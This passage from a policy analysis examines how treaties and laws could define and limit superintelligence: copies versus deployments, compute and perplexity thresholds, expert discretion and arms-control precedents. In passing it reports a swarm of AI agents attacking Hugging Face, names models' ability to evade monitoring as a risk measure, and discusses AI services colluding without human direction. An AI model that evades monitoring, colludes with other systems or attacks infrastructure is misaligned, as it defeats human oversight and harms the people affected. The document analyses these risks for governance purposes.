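"AI" can refer to a trained model (a file of parameters), one running copy of that model, or a deployment, meaning all the copies and the software that connects them. A definition should specify which of these it covers, as the example of Poplar shows. One copy of Poplar is not superintelligent by the petition's standard, since any good specialist does better work in her own field. But the million copies together will beat any single person at jobs that divide easily, such as checking every contract in a large company.

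The second comparison is lopsided, however, because Toyota also does many things that no single person can do. A law that compares a whole deployment with one human sets the bar too low, while comparing one copy with all humans together sets it so high that even Cedar might not reach it. It makes more sense to compare a copy with a person and a deployment with an organisation. The petition's phrase "all humans" doesn't settle which pairing applies, because it doesn't specify the unit on the AI side and is unclear about the unit on the human side.

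MIRI's treaty covers collective superintelligence better than the petition does. It defines AI as "a computational system", which is broad enough to include a million connected copies, and it forbids countries to "develop or deploy" a superintelligence, while the petition mentions only development. If a cloud company rented more computers and expanded Poplar from ten copies to a million, it would not have developed anything in the usual sense. Yet it could have turned a legal system into a forbidden one without changing any parameters, and possibly without the developer knowing.

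How much a million copies add depends on how well intelligence scales with numbers, which people dispute even for humans. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* estimated that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about the same factor. He concluded that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing, and blamed the way science is organised. Another commenter, a physicist who had worked on graphene, replied that the easy experiments get done first. He also doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

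AI copies would avoid some of the problems that slow down human organisations. Genewein and colleagues point out that a developer can duplicate an AI exactly, including everything it has learned on the job, and that copies can share experience directly instead of explaining it to one another. But identical copies also share blind spots, so if one copy of Poplar misunderstands a chemistry problem, the other 999,999 may well misunderstand it in the same way.

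### How many copies can a legal model have?

MIRI's treaty limits the computation that goes into training, and running a finished model isn't training. DeepSeek's V3, which the treaty would leave in use, gives an idea of what that permits. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them to produce each token, a fragment of text that averages three-quarters of an English word. Each of those parameters takes about two operations, which makes 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. Scher and colleagues rate an H100 chip at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so in theory one chip could produce

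9.89 × 10¹⁴ ÷ (7.4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 13,400 tokens a second.

Chips never get close to that, because they spend much of their time fetching data from memory. If each chip in a large data centre generates 1,000 tokens a second, shared among 50 copies, each copy writes 20 tokens a second, a modest speed for a commercial chatbot. That is about 900 words a minute, six times as fast as people talk.

A cluster of sixteen chips, which anyone may keep without monitoring, has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and V3's parameters fill about 671 of those. If each copy needs 1.4 gigabytes for the text it is working on, the remaining memory is enough for about 430 copies.

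| | 16 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Under MIRI's treaty | Unmonitored | Monitored |
| Copies of V3 running at once | About 430 | 5 million |
| Speed of each copy | Six times talking pace | Six times talking pace |
| Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | 50 years | 38 hours |

The last row shows how little the training limit restricts use. Every 38 hours, the owner of the larger site could use as much computation running V3 as the limit allows for training a new model, and could continue indefinitely. These copies are not equivalent to five million people, since V3 is well short of human level at many things. But the exemption for existing models would probably extend to those of late 2026, which are far more capable. They may need more computation for each token, so the same site might run fewer copies.

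Making a single copy faster is harder than building a large collective, which needs only more of the same chips. To produce a token for one copy, the chips have to read 37 billion parameters from memory, or 37 gigabytes at one byte each. Sixteen H100s can together read about 54,000 gigabytes a second, so one copy can't exceed about 1,450 tokens a second, or about 430 times talking pace, unless the software can produce several tokens from each reading. Maple would need better hardware or cleverer software.

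The treaty does give officials some power over how people use chips. Under Article VII, inspectors would watch large data centres continuously, and the Coalition Technical Body could slow down the chips or the connections between them. These restrictions are meant to distinguish running a model from training one. Scher and colleagues suggest, for example, connecting the chips with slow cables, which make training impractical but still let the chips run existing models. A data centre adapted in this way would suit Poplar very well. Scher and colleagues admit that verifying that nobody is creating a new AI is much easier than verifying that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. Article VI also lets the Executive Council cap the yearly production of AI chips, which would at least slow the growth in copies.

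Research on organising copies might escape the treaty too. Article VIII's list of restricted research includes better methods for training general-purpose AI, but not for getting many copies to cooperate. Article II's definition of the methods used to create frontier models expressly excludes techniques that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. Yet the commentary on Article VIII includes improvements in how models run among the advances the ban must cover. The Coalition Technical Body could rely on the general rule against research that materially advances toward superintelligence, but adding cooperation between copies to the list would be safer.

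### A limit on running

Aguirre's cap on running speed, 10²⁰ operations a second, covers this gap directly. His plan, set out in the chapter *How to not build AGI* of *Keep the Future Human*, would also require companies to report any system above 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly the speed of a thousand H100s. An appendix explains that the relevant figure for a network running steadily is approximately the total speed of its cluster.

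By that measure, the site with 100,000 H100s reaches 9.9 × 10¹⁹, just under the limit. If regulators counted the operations the chips actually performed on V3, the figure would be 7.4 × 10¹⁸, less than a tenth of the limit. The appendix should therefore specify rated or actual speed. The same choice affects Aguirre's other cap, of 10²⁷ operations that go into any one output. A project using the whole site would reach that cap in about four months by rated speed or four years by actual speed.

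Under the cap, all the computation that contributes to an output counts towards its total. That includes the combined computation of five million copies cooperating on one problem, but presumably not that of five million copies answering unrelated customers. The distinction is sensible, since a million colleagues are much more like a collective mind than a million separate conversations are. Aguirre would enforce it partly in hardware, with chips that can connect only to others on an approved list.

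The cap also limits both speed and collective superintelligence, because running a model twice as fast takes about twice as many operations a second, and so does running twice as many copies. Like every limit on computation, though, it weakens over time. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that better software cuts the computation needed for a given AI workload to about a third each year. After three years at that rate, the site could run 27 times as many copies at the same number of operations a second.

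ControlAI's proposals limit the running of AI systems only as a side effect. Miotti's cap on the computing power of each data centre is meant to delay illegal training, but a smaller data centre also runs fewer copies. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, a post on ControlAI's website, Leahy and Alfour reject a ban on new American data centres because it doesn't directly address the risks and still allows dangerous AI. They would prohibit superintelligence itself. Their objection is reasonable, but because the post doesn't limit the number of chips, ControlAI's definitions have to deal with very large collectives.

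### Large organisations as the comparison group

Genewein and colleagues avoid the question of units. They accept that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies, and they require the whole system to do better on virtually all tasks than the best a large, well-coordinated group of experts could achieve, whether through its most brilliant member or a team of the ideal size. A collective therefore can't qualify merely by being large, because the group it is compared with is large too. A brilliant individual mind still qualifies if it can outperform a whole research field.

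If their benchmark group, which spends ten years on a single problem, has 50,000 members, that comes to 500,000 years of work. Five million copies of V3, writing at six times talking pace around the clock instead of for 40 hours a week, would produce as many words as

5 million × 6 × 4.2 ≈ 126 million

people talking throughout their working hours. They would get through the experts' half a million years in about a day and a half. V3 plainly can't do in two days what a scientific field does in a decade, so the number of copies is a poor measure of collective ability. What limits such a collective is how good each copy is and how well the copies work together.

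Results from 2026 give a better idea of what large runs can do, and Genewein and colleagues list several that are still very expensive. They include a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can blow up in finite time, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the advantages of quantum computers. One run produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. Another found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that let an ordinary user take control of the machine, and drafted fixes. In drug research, teams of agents used tournaments to compare hypotheses about new uses for existing medicines.

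Most of this work fits Bostrom's description of what collectives do well. Agents can search different parts of Linux at the same time, and a program can check each flaw or each step of a formal proof independently. Human experts had already had years to work on some of these problems, so a solution is direct evidence that AI can outperform a research community on that task. But the list doesn't show how much of the success came from using many agents and how much from better models. The definition also requires superiority on virtually all tasks, while the list is mainly mathematics, software and science. Nothing on it suggests that a team of agents could run a hospital system or negotiate a treaty better than a large organisation can.

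The attack on Hugging Face by more than a thousand OpenAI agents shows that a group of agents can do serious harm long before it could outperform a large organisation at most things. A ban that used large organisations as its only comparison group would therefore take effect very late.

A regulator couldn't use the benchmark as a test, because nobody can hire 50,000 experts for ten years and deny them every tool invented since 2010. A regulator could instead use problems that large fields have already failed to solve, but these exist mostly in science and mathematics. Management and diplomacy have no agreed list of unsolved problems with checkable answers.

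Falling costs will also let more organisations assemble such a collective. Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed task to fall at least fourfold a year as hardware and software improve. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. A rule aimed at the few companies that can now afford very large runs would have to cover thousands of organisations by then.

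### Drexler's AI services

A collective can include different models and span several companies. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people had been too quick to imagine superintelligence as a single mind with its own goals. He expected AI to develop as a growing range of services, each performing a task for people. One of his examples is a translation service, which could become far better than any human translator and remain safe. Other services would design products, and some would develop new services. Together they could eventually do almost anything at a superintelligent level, even though none of them would be a general agent.

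Drexler thought this was both a better description of how AI was already developing and a safer way to develop it. In his account, AI research speeds itself up through many specialised tools that people direct, so an intelligence explosion wouldn't need a machine that rewrites itself. But he thought services could still help someone build a dangerous general agent, and could give more power to people with bad intentions.

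Such a system would be very hard to prohibit under any of the definitions. An inspector who examined the services one at a time would find a translator, a chip designer and several thousand other specialists, all as legal as AlphaFold is. Together, the services would outperform all humans on essentially all tasks, but they would make up a whole industry that no single developer had built, and each company could truthfully say that its own service did only one thing.

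A harm test would do no better unless someone had used the services to cause harm. MIRI's Article II requires the AI itself to be capable of the planning, but in Drexler's scenario the plan would come from whoever ordered the services. The rules on automated AI research would matter more, because ControlAI's draft British bill would still restrict services that developed other services without a person's approval at each stage. Drexler argued that human guidance need not slow AI research much. If he is right, many of the services he describes could comply with the draft.

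Whether the ban should cover this system depends on whether Drexler was right about its safety. If the services remain tools, the public would get most of the benefits of superintelligence without what MIRI fears. But if they start to act together without human direction, they become a collective superintelligence that nobody intended to build. Drexler argued that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt, though later writers have been less sure.

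### Could an exam drawn from human work detect quality?

Cedar would do extremely well in almost any exam, so the score-based definitions mostly cover it, but its lead over people is hard to measure. If the best specialist scores 97 out of 100 on a test of medical diagnosis, no system can beat her by more than three points. Under a definition that requires AI to outperform people "significantly", Cedar might then count as barely better than a good doctor. Tasks without a maximum score, such as contests against other systems or unsolved problems, avoid this limit.

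A system whose main advantage was an entirely new ability would be harder to detect. Bostrom inferred that such abilities are possible from cases where people lack a common one. Someone with congenital amusia, for example, can't recognise a simple tune, though the rest of their mind works normally. There may likewise be talents that every human lacks. A list of cognitive tasks drawn up by chimpanzees might have included finding fruit and judging a rival's mood, but not algebra. People would have done well on it, but their results wouldn't have shown what made them so much more powerful than chimpanzees.

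An AI might grasp how thousands of influences interact in an economy or a living cell as easily as people recognise a face, but be ordinary at everything else. No existing job consists of doing this, so a list drawn from human work would include it only indirectly, through tasks such as trading shares or designing drugs. The petition's definition would permit this system. A harm test might cover it, but an examiner wouldn't know which dangerous uses to look for. A drafter couldn't write a separate clause for the ability either, because no one can describe it.

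Bostrom's three forms also leave out breadth. Genewein and colleagues describe a system that performs at, but not above, expert level in a broad range of fields. They regard this as arguably a kind of superintelligence, between AGI and superintelligence as they define it. Such a system needn't be fast or numerous. But nobody has ever been an expert in everything, and a single mind that understood virology, computer security and politics might see connections that three separate specialists would miss. The word "match" in Sanders and Casar's summary would cover this system, but the petition's "outperform" would not.

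### Three clauses or one harm test?

Separate clauses have an advantage because officials can measure speed and numbers directly. They can count chips and operations before anything goes wrong, without having to interpret an exam. The three forms also call for different remedies. A company barred from running more models could still train a much better one, and a limit on training would not prevent it from running five million copies of an old model.

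Separate clauses would work badly as definitions, though. A statute might forbid minds 1,000 times as fast as a person's, groups of more than a million copies, and systems vastly more intelligent than any human. A developer could comply with all three clauses and still build a system that ran 500 times as fast as a person, in 500,000 copies, each slightly better than the best specialist. That system would be far more formidable than Maple or Poplar. The clauses would also forbid harmless systems, such as a translation service with two million copies.

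A single harm test covers systems that combine speed, collective and quality superintelligence, because it applies wherever a system's power comes from. It also needs no time limit and no choice between one human and all humans as the comparison. If Bostrom is right that any of the three forms can indirectly lead to the others, the law gains little by classifying them. As a definition, a single harm test has a stronger case than separate treatment, although the test is difficult to carry out.

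But a harm test still has to specify the scale at which it applies, because Poplar might be harmless on sixteen chips and dangerous on 100,000. If examiners assess a model only at the scale its developer uses, the developer can publish it and others can then run it at a larger scale. If they assess every model at the largest scale anyone could afford, they may have to forbid models that are harmless in practice. A reasonable compromise would be to assess a published model at the largest scale available, and a model that stays on its developer's computers at the scale its licence allows.

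Adding one sentence to the harm tests could settle most of this, by defining an AI to include all the copies and connected software working on the same task. The proposals that use these tests would also need a limit on running AI as well as on training it, which only Aguirre's has. The petition has no harm test, so its definition would need the same sentence about copies, and another giving humans and machines the same amount of time.

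## Can a regulator tell beforehand that a system would be superintelligent?

A harm test is difficult to run even on a finished system, and a regulator who waits until the system is finished may be too late. Developers spend months on pre-training and then more time on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. They often use the model inside the company before selling it. The abilities named in a definition of superintelligence could appear at any of these stages, and a ban has to stop the work before they do.

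Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can confidently predict a new AI's abilities before training, and that the field has no reliable way to forecast when dangerous abilities will arrive. Developers can extrapolate from small training runs to estimate fairly well how accurately a large model will predict text, but they can't work out which abilities will come with that accuracy. In November 2026 OpenAI published scores for how well its models since GPT-3.5 predict text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's response that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

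A regulator therefore needs a substitute for the definition. The table compares four.

| Substitute | What it measures | When it gives an answer | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The arithmetic used in training | Before training starts | Better methods get more ability from the same arithmetic |
| Predictive loss | How well a model predicts text after pre-training | During pre-training, or earlier as a forecast | It leaves out reinforcement learning, and developers can manipulate it |
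| Capability tests | Performance on chosen tasks | Once a partly trained model exists | Testers can miss an ability or choose the wrong tasks |
| Expert discretion | Whatever the experts consider relevant | At any stage | Experts can't predict abilities either, and developers can't predict the experts |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what the definitions describe. Under MIRI's treaty, officials could use these tests before training ends, but only on a system that already exists.

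### How quickly would a compute limit weaken?

Training compute is the only substitute in the table that gives a firm answer before a run begins. The trouble is that the answer means less each year. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* every year, then after *t* years a run at MIRI's upper limit will achieve what today would take

10²⁴ × *r*ᵗ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues use a factor of three. The Google DeepMind team behind *From AGI to ASI* cites a newer estimate of about six.

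An experiment by Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, implies a lower figure. They trained small models on different combinations of the publicly known training methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, six years of better data reduced the computation needed 12-fold, and six years of better training methods reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two effects multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

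| Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Years until 10²² FLOP does what 10²⁴ does now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 7.3 |
| 3-fold | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 |

The last column is the most worrying, because anyone may train with up to 10²² FLOP without approval. By the paper's figure, training that is illegal today would need no permission in a little over four years unless officials lowered the limits. They would also have to lower the limit on unmonitored hardware, which starts at sixteen H100 chips and would reach a single chip in two and a half years if it fell by a factor of three each year. Scher and colleagues expect that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that governments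 could or should monitor them. If the treaty's restrictions on research worked, the limits would erode more slowly than in any row of the table.

The 1.9-fold figure is probably too low for runs near the limit. Patel and Han's models used a hundred-thousandth of the computation that MIRI would allow, and many improvements save more at larger scale, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* The experiment also left out reinforcement learning. Its finding about data still poses a problem for MIRI's treaty, which would control data curation, because an inspector will have more trouble recognising an unusually good collection of text than an unapproved algorithm.

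The newest evidence comes from METR. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss, a measure of prediction error, of OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

It would be a mistake to put 7.1 into the formula above, because loss falls both when a company trains with more computation and when its methods improve. A compute limit would prevent the first, and OpenAI's chart doesn't separate the two. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same scores plotted against training FLOP, which a regulator would also need.

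gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the jump happened because OpenAI solved a problem that had kept it from scaling up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once and trained larger models. If so, the steep slope may not last, but such a jump would still undermine a compute limit. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, two years of them would cut it ninefold, and a regulator who had planned for steady erosion would face the whole reduction within months.

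### Measuring prediction instead of arithmetic

A limit on loss would avoid this particular weakness, since better methods lower the loss whether or not they use more computation. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using loss to compare developers and set shared safety standards. He argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mostly from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that the other techniques make use of what this training produces.

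Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the beginning and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose it gives "really" a probability of 0.5, then "like" 0.25, then "chocolate" 0.2. The negative natural logarithms of these numbers are 0.69, 1.39 and 1.61, and their average is

(0.69 + 1.39 + 1.61) ÷ 3 = 1.23.

That average is the loss, also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 3.4, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 3.4 equally likely words. Lower values are better on both scales.

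On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, based a policy on this measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". As Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, companies would agree on a series of thresholds and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The thresholds could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman don't specify where it should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

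This proposal would let companies build a superintelligence but limit how far it could surpass people. Like the petition's "significantly" and Bostrom's "greatly exceeds", the limit is an attempt to define how far is too far. Perplexity is an odd choice of measure because it doesn't compare AI with people. A human score on the same test wouldn't help much either, because language models surpassed people at predicting the next token years ago, when they were still plainly worse at most other things.

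Perplexity has more support as a measure of progress. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who isn't sure it is the right metric but considers it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently. He also quotes Cotra, who calls it a natural metric for setting limits.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

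The most serious problem is that it ignores reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports the figures he used, which compare loss with an index of overall capability.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A regulator who had set the threshold at a loss of 0.9 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable by 12 points. The losses are also very close together. If they are natural logarithms, GPT-4o typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, and GPT-4.5 about 42%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their index scores were 130, 133 and 140.

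Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pre-training scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 slightly above GPT-4's score would have blocked GPT-4.5 and little else until 2026, even though OpenAI's models learned to reason through long problems and work as agents during that time.

Kaplan also objects that developers can change the number, since it depends on the mixture of training data and the format of the evaluation. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives an extreme example: a model that never outputs the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, however capable it is. An inspector would notice that trick, but there may be subtler ones. Even honest figures are hard to compare. oaoage notes that because OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on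 their own private code, only the slopes of their curves are comparable. A regulator would need a common test text, kept secret so that nobody trained on it.

The remaining objection is that if a limit covers only pre-training, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also cites Anthropic's reply that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train, and would then be ready to move quickly when the limit rose.

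Ivanov has tried to estimate how much a cap would slow progress. Among 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year even with perplexity held constant. The best such models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. A cap might therefore leave about 52% of the progress in place, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply directly to the leading companies, and a company forbidden to improve its pre-training would presumably make faster progress on everything else. Halving the pace could still be worthwhile because it would delay superintelligence, but nobody could use the cap to determine whether the next model was superintelligent.

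Loss has also fallen much faster since February without a similar change in the trend of broader capability scores, including the Epoch Capabilities Index. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the faster fall in loss is partly an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though he notes that OpenAI's test set was small and that the company changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

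Anthropic would combine several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. That seems wiser than relying on loss alone, but the measures will sometimes conflict, and someone will have to decide which matters.

### Letting experts decide

MIRI's treaty gives much of that job to its Coalition Technical Body, and ControlAI's policy brief gives similar powers to a board of experts. Such a body can examine the training code, the data and copies of the unfinished model together, so it could notice that a run well under the compute limit used an unusually powerful method. It can also judge factors that nobody has quantified and that a FLOP count misses. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends on three such factors: how carefully its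 developer trains it, how well people can see what it is doing, and whether the developer is willing or required to hold it back.

This approach is also faster than amending a treaty, which takes years. The head of MIRI's proposed technical body could immediately lower the FLOP thresholds, shrink the permitted chip clusters or widen the research restrictions if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could block approval, even if it merely found the change inconvenient.

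The only advantage of expert discretion is that it lets regulators be cautious more flexibly than a formula allows. Experts can't read a model's future abilities from its code any better than its developer can, and specialists' forecasts have been poor even for the near future. Greenblatt, for example, expected AI to speed up AI research this year by far less than METR now estimates.

This flexibility creates a financial risk for developers. Suppose a company plans a run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, gets written approval and begins. Two months later the technical body cuts the upper limit to a third of its previous value. Article IV requires a country that discovers a run above the thresholds to halt it, and the run can resume only with the body's approval. The company may lose its money even though it followed every rule. Reading the treaty more carefully wouldn't have protected it, because Article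 IV lets inspectors withhold approval but doesn't list the permitted reasons. The same arrangement in a criminal statute would raise a fair-notice problem.

A law could limit the damage by separating the power to stop a run from the power to punish. Experts could halt an approved run at any time, but the developer would commit an offence only by continuing after the order, so no engineer would go to prison for failing to predict the experts' decision. Regulators could also issue binding rulings in advance, as tax authorities do, and compensate companies whose approved runs they later stopped, though developers would still find it difficult to plan.

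### How arms control treaties draw the line

Treaty drafters have met versions of this problem before, and they have defined forbidden weapons by quantity, by design and by intended use.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit of 150 kilotons is a precedent for MIRI's thresholds. The limit left little room for arguments about wording, but the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed for years about how to estimate an explosion's size from its seismic waves, and the treaty entered into force only in 1990. Counting FLOP in a monitored data centre should be easier than estimating the size of an explosion.

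The analogy is limited because kilotons measure the destructive energy of an explosion, while FLOP measure the computation used to make an AI. A 151-kiloton test is also barely worse than a 150-kiloton one. Because designers couldn't predict yields exactly, the two governments agreed not to treat one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as violations. Anyone who fears that superintelligence could cause extinction would be unable to allow its developers the same occasional breaches.

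The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 illustrates Kaplan's point about incentives. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for setting limits below what countries already have, since it made the naval powers scrap dozens of capital ships. But it capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers and not of cruisers, so the same powers competed to build large cruisers until a further treaty in 1930. A limit on pre-training that left reinforcement learning unrestricted would similarly encourage developers to scale up reinforcement learning.

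The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers covers laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if they have other combat functions. Armies can therefore keep lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, even if these sometimes injure eyes. A definition based on design suits a technology whose engineers choose what it does. An optical engineer knows from a beam's power and wavelength whether it can damage a retina. But an AI developer doesn't choose a model's abilities one by one and may discover some of them months after training, so a company could create a superintelligence while designing an office assistant.

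The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. This test of intended use covers chlorine, which cities need for clean water, and chemicals that nobody has invented yet. The Novichok nerve agents were illegal as weapons well before 2019, when governments added them to the convention's lists of chemicals for special control. An AI law could likewise combine a general rule, which doesn't go out of date, with a list that inspectors can check.

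Intention is a much weaker guide for AI than for chemicals. Sarin can't act on its own, and chemists know how poisonous it is before a factory makes any. A superintelligence might be dangerous even if its developers meant well, and they wouldn't know beforehand. The condition about type and quantity is more useful, because a regulator could ask whether a run's size and training data fit its stated purpose. A protein model trained on protein structures would pass, but a company that wanted 10²⁵ FLOP and most of the internet to build a drug-discovery tool would have to explain why it needed them. The question wouldn't help with a developer whose stated purpose is a general assistant, because almost any amount of data and computation is consistent with that.
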